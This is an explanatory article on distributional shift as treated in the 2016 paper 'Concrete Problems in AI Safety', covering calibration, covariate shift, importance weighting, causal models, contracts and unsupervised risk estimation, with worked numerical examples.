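# Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016): the problem, the proposed remedies and what later work found

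## The problem as the 2016 paper states it

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data it receives in use. A system can pass every test on the first kind of data and then fail on the second, often with no sign of the failure in its output. Researchers had worked on the problem for years under several names. It became part of AI safety in June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five research problems about accidents.

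Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while working at Google Brain, Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and it sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. In "negative side effects" and "reward hacking", the designer writes down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. In "scalable oversight", the designer has the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often. The other two problems are "safe exploration", which concerns dangerous experiments during learning, and distributional shift. In both, the objective is correct and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the system decides badly because its training data were too few or poorly chosen,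 or because its model could not express what it needed to learn. The abstract and overview use the term "distributional shift", while the full treatment in Section 7 is headed "Robustness to Distributional Change"; the two terms mean the same thing.

In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei describes how the paper came about. He had found useful work on how learning systems fail, but it was scattered across separate literatures and often tied to one application. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, meanwhile, warned about machines smarter than people. Amodei wanted something between the two, with general lessons about systems that engineers were already building or soon would be.

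"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also credits informal postings by two of its authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, with inspiring parts of the document, though it does not tie those postings to Section 7. One of them, Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), has a clear link to that section. It called machine learning models "fragile" because they are trained to fit one particular distribution and can perform arbitrarily poorly when that distribution changes. It also said that researchers had almost no practically useful conditions under which a model trained in one situation would work in another. Much of Section 7 is a search for such conditions.

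The paper was well received. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, and Amodei told Conn's audience that even critics of long-term AI worries, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, had praised it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it on behalf of a funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, while disclosing that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of that organisation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the paper's list of problems as a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of the five with real cases. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, so that methods from one field can be used in the other.

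### The examples

Amodei and colleagues open Section 7 by noting that people make mistakes the first time they fly an airplane or look after children. It helps people to recognise their own ignorance and not to assume that old habits will carry over. Amodei and colleagues call this skill "often rare" in people, and say that machine learning systems lack it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a fictional cleaning robot as its running example. The robot has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, but the same materials could do a lot of damage in an office. (The overview in Section 2 reverses the example, so that habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, uses the factory-to-office version.) The office may also contain pets, which the robot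 has never come across and tries to wash with soap. This failure is slightly different from the first, because the robot's training gave it no right way to treat pets, whereas its use of harsh materials was right in training and became wrong in the office. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later added a case like that of the pets, in which a robot throws out an employee's new plant as rubbish.

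The speech example describes a real problem that some of the authors had seen while training recognisers. A recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Accents have a similar effect. Amodei described recognisers that do well on unaccented American speakers against a quiet background and terribly on anyone else. Accuracy can drop a lot even when a person would hardly notice that the data had changed. Steinhardt's essay cites an experiment by Daumé and Marcu in which a program that picks out names in text was right 92% of the time on one dataset and 58% on another that looked much the same.

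In the interview Amodei added a case that had already done harm. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei thought this was partly because the training photographs showed mostly white people, but also blamed the classifier itself. The software should have detected that the picture was unlike its training data and treated any label with great caution. The incident seems at odds with Olah's announcement, which said all five problems were minor at the time but would matter for future systems.

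The remaining examples in Section 7 describe the consequences of mistakes. A classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human inspection. A language model produces offensive text while rating it as unproblematic. An autonomous agent wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity, judges the risk of overload to be low, and overloads the grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts more harm from agents than from systems that only make recommendations, since a person may have no chance to correct an agent's action before it takes effect.

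Safety checks that rely on trained models are also vulnerable to distributional shift. A vehicle might use a vision system to decide whether its route is clear. If a scene is unlike the system's training data, the check can fail silently, and everything that depends on it proceeds as if the route were clear. Adding a learned check to a learned system therefore gives less protection than it seems to, particularly when both were trained on similar data and the same odd scene can fool both.

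### Why confidence makes an error worse

A clinic might use software to read scans and have a doctor review every diagnosis made with less than 90% confidence. The doctor could catch a wrong diagnosis made with 60% confidence, but one made with 97% confidence would go into the patient's file without review.

Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans a month. It is 95% confident in 800 of its diagnoses, and 95% of those are right, so 40 errors a month skip the doctor's review. Then the clinic buys a different scanner. The software is still 95% confident in 800 diagnoses a month, but only 70% of them are right, so 240 errors skip review. The doctor has no more scans to review than before, so nobody at the clinic has a reason to suspect a problem. If the software's confidence had dropped to 70% along with its accuracy, the doctor would have reviewed all 800 scans. That would have been much more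 work, but no wrong diagnosis would have skipped review, and the extra scans would have shown the clinic that something was wrong.

The software lost its calibration, meaning that its stated confidence no longer matched its actual accuracy. When a calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A wrong answer given with high confidence is an overconfident error. Confidence thresholds like the clinic's are a common way to decide when a human should check an answer, but they don't flag overconfident errors.

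A program can be well calibrated and still be bad at its task. If nine in ten of the clinic's patients are healthy, a program that calls every scan healthy with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling sick patients from healthy ones. Calibration is also relative to a particular body of data, so the software could be calibrated on scans from the old scanner but not on scans from the new one.

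### The formal setting and the two-part standard

Amodei and colleagues describe the problem using two probability distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a scan, and y is the correct answer, such as the true diagnosis. The model is trained on p0 and deployed on p\*, which may differ from p0. The authors call p\* the test distribution, but "deployment distribution" is clearer because ordinary test sets usually come from p0. They mention other formulations, such as one in which the data drift gradually while the system keeps learning, but choose this one for simplicity.

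What a designer wants to know is the model's risk, its expected error, in deployment. For a model f and a loss function ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is, the risk is

R\*(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to p\*.

The same quantity under p0 is easy to estimate by running the model on held-back training examples and counting its mistakes. Doing this under p\* requires correct answers for the deployment data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that labelled examples (inputs with their correct answers attached) are plentiful in training but scarce or absent in deployment, so the designer can see the new inputs but not how often the model gets them wrong. For example, a hospital can pay specialists to label a hundred thousand old scans, but it bought the software so that specialists would not have to label the new ones.

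"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets the goal that a model "performs reasonably" on p\*, meaning that it often performs well there and knows when it is performing badly. Ideally, it would respond to performing badly by acting conservatively or asking a human. A model can "know" this only in the sense that it outputs a confidence that falls, or an estimate of its own error that rises, when its accuracy falls.

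The standard gives no figure for "often" and no threshold for "badly", so whoever builds a system must supply both. Elsewhere in Section 7, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asks for the firmer standard of statistical assurances about how often undetected failures will occur.

A system can meet either half without the other. A speech recogniser that gets accented speech wrong but assigns low confidence to every wrong word meets only the second. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement by Christiano and Greg Brockman, states the same two steps more plainly, saying that systems should be robust to changes in the data, "or at least fail gracefully". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a broader research roadmap, uses a similar division to separate whole fields of work. It puts withstanding hazards under "Robustness" and identifying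 them under "Monitoring". Schulman and Steinhardt helped write both this roadmap and the 2016 paper.

One obstacle to aiming for the first half alone, by building models that are always right, is that the training data may not settle what "right" is. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a classifier whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs, and which may have no way to infer that wild cats count as cats. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, applies the point to agents. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and each possibility fits the training data equally well. More skill at making coffee will not supply the missing information. The robot can only recognise that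 it is missing and ask, or leave the vase alone.

In the 2016 paper, a robot also knocks over a vase, because its designer rewarded it only for moving a box. Amodei and colleagues classify this as a side effect, caused by a fault in the objective, while Plaut treats the broken vase as a matter of distributional shift. Both descriptions seem fair, and which one fits depends on whether someone wrote the robot's goal as a formula or the robot learned it from examples. The more of its goals a system learns from data, the less sharply the 2016 grouping separates side effects from distributional shift. Plaut argues that many safety failures are fundamentally failures under shift, with exceptions such as faults already present in training and harm from several agents that are each safe alone.

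### The directions the paper proposes

Section 7 is mostly a review. Its authors say that a full survey would need a paper of its own, and they pick out a few approaches as illustrations:

- Assume that only the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same (covariate shift), and reweight the training examples to resemble the deployment data.
- Choose a family of models rich enough to contain the true relation (a well-specified model), so that a single best model serves both distributions.
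- Model how the inputs themselves arise, which allows other assumptions about what stays fixed.
- Make assumptions about some features of the data and leave the rest open (a partially specified model), as econometricians do.
- Estimate a model's risk on new data without the correct answers (unsupervised risk estimation).
- Train on many different distributions, in the hope that the model will then cope with one it has not met.
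- Once the system detects a shift, have it ask a human, gather more information or fall back on a way of acting known to be safe (a conservative policy).
- Treat the shift as a case of counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if the world differed in a stated way.
- Build systems that come with a contract, a stated condition that guarantees their performance and that is easier to check than "the two distributions are identical".

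For a first experiment the authors suggest a speech recogniser that stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech.

Most of this list is about how far to trust a system's predictions, but the worst accidents in the examples involve systems that act. Amodei and colleagues were aware of this gap, and called the proper response to unfamiliar situations a "mostly unexplored" challenge for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. In an agenda that cites work from as late as 2026, Plaut still finds that the detection of shift is widely studied in settings such as image classification but much less so for agents, where Plaut sees the greatest risks.

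## Theory: what must stay the same for a guarantee to hold

If the training and deployment distributions could differ in every respect, no amount of training data would be evidence about deployment. Any guarantee therefore has to assume that something stays the same between them. The approaches in Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differ in what they assume stays the same, and in whether anyone would notice if that assumption were false.

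### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The most studied assumption is covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable). The inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input does not, so p0(y|x) = p\*(y|x). *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

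Under this assumption, a designer can estimate the risk in deployment without a single correct answer from deployment. The method is importance weighting, which counts each training example w(x) = p\*(x)/p0(x) times:

R\*(f) = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to p0.

In general, the weight must be the ratio of the joint probabilities, p\*(x)p\*(y|x) / p0(x)p0(y|x). Under covariate shift, the terms in y cancel, leaving p\*(x) / p0(x), which depends only on inputs the designer can see.

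Suppose the cleaning robot looks at a floor and picks a cleaning product. In its 1,000 labelled training cases, it picks wrongly on 18 of 900 dry floors (2%) and 30 of 100 wet floors (30%), a training error of 4.8%. In the building where it will work, half the floors are wet, so each dry case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each wet case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted number of mistakes is 18 × 0.556 + 30 × 5 = 160 in 1,000, so the estimated error in the new building is 16%, over three times the training error.

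The estimate is less reliable than its 1,000 cases suggest, because the 100 wet cases carry half the total weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which is 360 here. If only 1% of the training floors had been wet, each of the ten wet cases would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. One more mistake on a wet floor would then raise the estimate by five percentage points. If the robot had never seen a wet floor in training, p0(x) would be zero and the weight undefined. Amodei and colleagues note that, in general, the variance of the weighted estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close together.

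When training and deployment inputs do not overlap, the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same becomes hard to state, because the training distribution does not define a correct answer for inputs that never occur in it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in p(y|x) is ill-defined in this case. It proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from finite samples, though these must include some answers from deployment.

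The 2016 paper's main objection concerns this requirement. It calls covariate shift a very strong and untestable assumption. Suppose the wet floors in training were wet with water, but many in the new building are wet with cooking oil, which looks the same to the robot's camera. The right product for the same image has changed. If the robot now picks the wrong product on 60% of wet floors, its true error is 31%, while the weighted estimate is still 16%. The unlabelled images would not reveal the difference. This is worse for safety than high variance, which shows up in the effective sample size.

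### Weighted training in deep networks

A designer can also use the weights to retrain a model for the new conditions. In the floor example, a mistake on a wet floor would count nine times as much during training as one on a dry floor. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that such weighting often makes no lasting difference to a deep neural network.

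"What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?" (2019) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with one class weighted more heavily than the other by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. A penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularization) restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values during training, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not.

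A simple model, such as a straight line through curved data, has to make mistakes somewhere, and the importance weights influence where. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, illustrate it with a linear classifier. Giving an example a weight of three is the same as including it three times. Long training with the usual loss function moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and extra copies of an example don't change where that boundary is.

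Wang and colleagues blame the loss function, not the size of the network. The usual loss shrinks exponentially as a model grows more confident in a right answer. When they used a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss. But in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that weights also lose their effect with squared error, which does not shrink exponentially, in linear models with more parameters than examples and in very wide networks. Their proof covers methods that change the weights during training, including most forms of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data.

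Stopping training early is another way to keep the effect of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network took 183 steps to separate the two rare digits from each other. With them, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution.

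Weighted training has also become more practical for large networks. The weights p\*(x)/p0(x) are easy to estimate for two kinds of floor but very hard to estimate for raw images. Dynamic importance weighting estimates them from the network's own internal features and updates them as those features change. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made this much faster, with similar or better accuracy. The method does not assume covariate shift, but it needs a small labelled sample from deployment, and every situation in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in training. It therefore does not address the hardest version of the problem, in which deployment supplies no labels.

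These results don't undermine the 16% estimate for the robot. Importance weighting can still measure a finished model's error, however it was trained, if covariate shift holds and the distributions overlap enough.

### Well-specified models

Importance weights are unnecessary if the designer's family of models contains the true relation between inputs and answers. Suppose the truth is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the deployment inputs between 2 and 3. The best straight line for the training range is y = x − 1/6, which predicts about 2.8 at x = 3 instead of 9. The best line for the deployment range is y = 5x − 37/6, so a designer who fits straight lines needs a different model for each range. A designer who fits quadratic curves can use y = x² for both, even though the ranges do not overlap and the weights are undefined.

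*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems, maximum likelihood needs no data from deployment if the model family contains the true relationship between inputs and answers. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training answers most probable, and no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor in this setting. With n training examples, the excess error shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. The matrix I_S measures how much information training inputs carry about the model's parameters, and I_T measures the same for deployment inputs. The error is large when deployment depends on parameters that the training inputs hardly constrain. Weighting the training examples can help when the model family is wrong, but the proof for that case requires a limit on the size of the weights.

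However, real model families are usually misspecified. Amodei and colleagues suggest using very expressive families, such as large neural networks or even the set of all Turing machines (idealised computer programs), but they do not think this removes the problem entirely. A finite amount of data only allows learning among programs up to a certain length. If the program that describes nature is longer, the family is still misspecified in practice, and nature might not be describable by a program at all.

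A richer family also leaves more models that fit the training data equally well. A family that includes cubic curves contains y = x², but noisy points between 0 and 1 only weakly constrain the cubic term, which could dominate the prediction at x = 3. Amodei and colleagues suggest measuring this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means retraining the model on many random resamples of the data and checking how much the predictions vary. They were unsure how well this would work for neural networks on unfamiliar data.

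### Generative models

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that covariate shift is a natural assumption when the input causes the answer. Often the answer causes the input instead. A disease causes its symptoms, so during an epidemic the share of sick people, p(y), rises while the symptoms of a sick person, p(x|y), stay the same, which is called label shift. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. To use such assumptions, a designer builds a generative model, which describes how the inputs arise.

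Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same unlabelled data exactly and still lead to different conclusions. For example, a test might be positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In training, 10% of people are sick, so 18% test positive and half of those are sick. Later, 26% test positive. Under covariate shift, half of the positives are still sick, and about 14% of all people are sick. Under label shift, the share of sick people q must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26, so q = 20% and 69% of the positives are sick.

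One advantage of the label shift assumption is that unlabelled data can sometimes refute it. If 95% of people tested positive, no value of q could explain that, and the designer would know that something else had changed. Amodei and colleagues call generative assumptions "typically more testable" because they do not concern only the unseen answers.

The disadvantage is that a generative model can be wrong in more ways. A classifier only has to separate cats from dogs, while a generative model of the same photographs also has to describe fur, lighting and furniture. When its description is poor, fitting it to more unlabelled data can improve how it describes the furniture but make the boundary between cats and dogs less accurate. Amodei and colleagues cite a large empirical literature showing that methods of this kind perform very poorly when the model is misspecified.

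### Partially specified models

The example of a partially specified model in the 2016 paper is a form of linear regression:

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0.

Here x is a list of numbers, ⟨w\*, x⟩ is their weighted sum with unknown coefficients w\*, and v is noise. The noise must average zero for every input but may otherwise have any distribution. For instance, it can be lopsided, or larger for some inputs than for others.

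This is enough to find w\*. Since the noise averages zero whatever x is, the average of x times v is also zero. Replacing v with y − ⟨w\*, x⟩ gives

E[x xᵀ] w\* = E[x y].

We can estimate both averages from the training data. The equation has exactly one solution if no input is a fixed linear combination of the others. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

The same assumption makes w\* the best choice after the inputs change. For any other coefficients w, the expected squared error in deployment is

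E\*[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²] = E\*[⟨w\* − w, x⟩²] + E\*[v²].

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero at every x. The first term on the right is zero when w = w\*, and the second does not depend on w. The error can still rise if deployment is noisier than training, but no other predictor would do better.

The guarantee holds under any change in the inputs and many changes in the noise, as long as the average answer for each input still follows the same linear rule. The regression therefore needs a weaker assumption than covariate shift, but the objection that the assumption is untestable still applies, because checking it requires correct answers from deployment.

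Most of these tools come from econometrics, where researchers rarely trust a full model of an economy. The generalised method of moments extends the calculation above by choosing parameters so that quantities which should average zero do so in the data. Where E[v|x] = 0 fails, researchers can use an instrumental variable, which influences x but affects y only through x. Limited-information maximum likelihood, which dates from 1949, estimates one equation of a larger system without specifying the others in full. Amodei and colleagues also count unsupervised risk estimation as partial specification when it models only a system's errors. They left open whether the approach could handle complex situations or would only give cautious predictions in simple ones.

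### Shifts as changes in a causal system

Fixed relations between variables often reflect fixed mechanisms in the world. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests treating distributional shift as a kind of counterfactual. A causal model answers counterfactual questions by giving each variable its own mechanism, which sets its value from its direct causes. In such a model, a shift is an intervention that replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. For example, rain makes floors wet, and wet floors make people slip. Installing better doormats changes how rain affects the floors, but not how wet floors affect people.

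A learner with the right causal model only needs to update the part that changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect, and finds that the causally correct one adapts many times faster when the intervention is on the cause. Finding out which mechanism changed is difficult because two different interventions can produce the same inputs.

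The main example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If the records show less listening than before, customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a database fault may have recorded zero activity for customers who listen as much as ever.

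They simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, without the new labels. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new inputs to old labelled ones and assumes the outcomes have stayed the same. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
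|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when behaviour changed. After the database fault, it was worse than ignoring the shift because it treated active customers with false zeros as inactive.

The proposed remedy is to reproduce each change on old data with known answers. If a fault has deleted 60% of customers' ages, the engineers delete ages at the same rate from the old records. They then reweight those records to match the current customers on the features the fault did not touch, and score the model. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate, but on loan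 defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a better F1 estimate.

These results depend on knowing which parts of the data pipeline changed, and in the main experiments Leest and colleagues gave the method that information. When they introduced four faults at once and hid some of them, the estimates got worse with each hidden fault. In a twelve-week trial of the streaming example, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. Reweighting on the untouched features still assumes that customers with similar values for those features behave as they did before.

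### What a robust agent must have learned

A causal model helps an agent cope with shifts, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs one to cope with a wide enough range of shifts. Anyone who could observe the agent's choices under all those shifts could reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot must choose between a mop for water and a degreaser for oil, with equal reward for either correct choice. An experimenter replaces the spill with oil with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. The best choice switches to the degreaser when the total probability of oil reaches 0.5. If an optimal robot switches at p = 0.375, the original probability of oil, q, must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5, so q = 0.2. Repeating this with other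 interventions reveals how the variables affect one another, including variables that the agent cannot observe.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions on the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant, without regard to the other variables.
- The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise the agent could ignore them.
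- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This covers classification but not most robots.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but never its average.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because it also covers any agent that can cope without being told. If the agent's choices are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for everything that influences the reward. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

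Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, relax the condition about the agent's influence on its surroundings. They extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and uses tools. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result about recovering an environment's dynamics from an agent's policy. Those dynamics give the probability that an action leads from one state to another, which does not always determine what causes what within a state.

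Today's capable agents may still lack good causal models, in which case the theorem implies that they will do badly under some shift in the set. Training data may not contain enough information to learn such a model. In the disease example, the training data alone cannot show whether x causes y or y causes x, yet the right response to a shift depends on which is true. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which tests systems that plan with learned models of the world, reports that even modest shifts from the training data make planning substantially worse. Some researchers build in the causal structure instead of relying on learning it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that represents shifts as interventions and tracks its uncertainty about both the current state and the kind of environment it is in.

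### Contracts

In software engineering, a contract states what a component guarantees and under what condition. A search routine may be guaranteed to find an item quickly if the list is sorted, which a programmer can check before calling it. Most machine learning systems have only an implicit contract, that they perform well if the training and deployment distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this "extremely brittle", since the condition rarely holds in practice and is difficult to check.

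The weaker conditions that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" favors are not always easier to check. Comparing the inputs alone can show that two distributions differ, but the covariate shift assumption can fail even when the inputs look exactly as expected. The weak condition in the regression example is also hard to check, because it concerns answers that the designer does not have.

Two other proposals set conditions on the system's behaviour. Reachability analysis lets a system pursue its task only while a known conservative policy could still bring it to safety. For example, a drone might have to keep enough charge to land. It can check this during flight without knowing whether its camera images resemble the training data, but it still needs an accurate battery reading and a sound estimate of the energy required to land. Model repair alters a trained model until it satisfies a stated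 safety property. Limits on where a robotaxi may drive similarly give up some usefulness for a condition that the operator can check.

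## Controlled experiments: estimating error without labels and training on varied data

Like importance weighting, unsupervised risk estimation aims to estimate a model's error in deployment without new labels, but it may work even when the deployment data differ completely from the training data. Amodei and colleagues saw this as its main attraction. Even when the model cannot predict accurately, the estimator only has to output a large error, and the system can then stop or ask for help.

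*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) appeared in the same month as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The main assumption of its method is that the input has three parts, or views, which are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. This assumption does not involve the training data.

### Three classifiers and no answers

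Suppose the cleaning robot has three programs that judge whether a floor is wet. One uses the camera, one uses the sound of the wheels and one uses how much the wheels slip. Half the floors are wet, and each program is equally accurate on wet and dry floors. Their errors are independent given the true answer, so a mistake by one program doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. In a new building, the camera and sound programs agree on 74% of floors, camera and slip on 66%, and sound and slip on 62%.

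Two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a1 and a2, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is

c12 = (2a1 − 1)(2a2 − 1).

Here c12 = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and in the same way c13 = 0.32 and c23 = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the camera program's accuracy:

(2a1 − 1)² = c12 · c13 / c23 = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

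So 2a1 − 1 = 0.8, and the camera program is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the sound program and 70% for the slip program, without anyone checking a floor. Two programs would not be enough, because they give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the programs share errors. Suppose an unfamiliar coating on a fifth of the floors makes all three give the same wrong answer, while they perform as before on the rest. The camera program's true accuracy drops to 72%, but the formula's estimate of it rises to 91%, because the shared errors make the programs agree more often, on 79%, 73% and 70% of floors.

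The method also cannot detect swapped labels. The equation for (2a1 − 1)² allows 2a1 − 1 to be either 0.8 or −0.8, so programs that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a classifier for the digits 0 and 1 whose definitions someone reverses after training. The unlabelled images would not reveal the change. Their method picks the matching of labels that gives the lowest error, which they call the "optimistic risk". Roughly speaking, this equals the true risk as long as the model is still right more often than it is wrong. Assuming the lowest error is the wrong choice for a safety check, but the data provide no other way to choose between the matchings.

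### What the theorem adds

Researchers had used agreement between classifiers to estimate their accuracy since the 1970s. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea from counts of right and wrong answers to continuous losses such as the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. A wrong answer to a yes/no question has a log loss of 0.92 if the model was 60% confident and 3.51 if it was 97% confident, whereas in a simple count both are one error.

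Their model adds up a score from each view for each possible answer. For view v, let M_v be a table whose entry (i, j) is the average score for answer i when the true answer is j, and let π_j be the share of cases in which the answer is j. The risk is then

R = E[A(x)] − Σ_j π_j Σ_v (M_v)_jj,

where A(x) depends only on the input and the model. To find the tables without labels, they use the fact that independent views have averages that multiply. If h_v is the list of scores from view v, then

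E[h_1 h_2ᵀ] = M_1 diag(π) M_2ᵀ.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the left side. Equations like this for each pair of views, and one for all three together, determine the tables and the shares, except for which answer is which. The method is an example of the partial specification described earlier, because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of the scores. It also doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how far the deployment data are from the training data.

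The number of unlabelled examples needed does not depend on how many parameters the model has. It grows with the number of possible answers (roughly as the cube, in practice), and it is also higher when one answer is rare or a view is nearly uninformative. If the robot's slip program guessed at random, c13 and c23 would both be zero and the formula would give 0/0.

To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang built images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each image they drew three examples of the same digit and took every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a classifier on 10,000 such images, then changed the brightness of the test images by an amount that depended on distance from the centre. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, they estimated the risk accurately at every strength of distortion they tried. They also used the estimates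 to retrain the classifier without new labels. Under mild distortion the retrained classifier did worse than the original, but under strong distortion it nearly matched a classifier trained on labelled images of the same kind.

The experiment was constructed to satisfy the method's assumption, and it confirms that the mathematics works when that assumption holds. Ordinary handwriting would violate it, because when someone leaves the top of a 4 open, parts of the image are related even after we know that the digit is a 4. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within each style of 4 can be enough, under some further conditions, but they leave open whether the risk can be estimated from views that are partly dependent. They also describe their theorem as a contract under which the estimated error is close to the true one if the views are independent. As with the coated floors, a user may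 have no way to tell when the views are not independent.

### Estimators that use the model's own confidence

Few deployed systems have three independent views, and most later estimators rely on a single model's outputs. Average thresholded confidence, a method from 2022, starts with labelled data from the training distribution. If the model gets 90% of these examples right, the designer finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers exceed, for example 0.7. If only 75% of its answers exceed 0.7 in deployment, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The model does not have to be calibrated, but its confidence must fall when its accuracy does. The clinic's software in the earlier example stayed just as confident after the change of scanner, so this method would have missed the extra errors.

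Agreement-on-the-line, also from 2022, compares many networks. As conditions change, the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows the same straight-line trend as their accuracy, so researchers can estimate accuracy without labels by measuring agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, warn that agreement can also rise when the predictions are consistently wrong, which is again the problem of shared errors.

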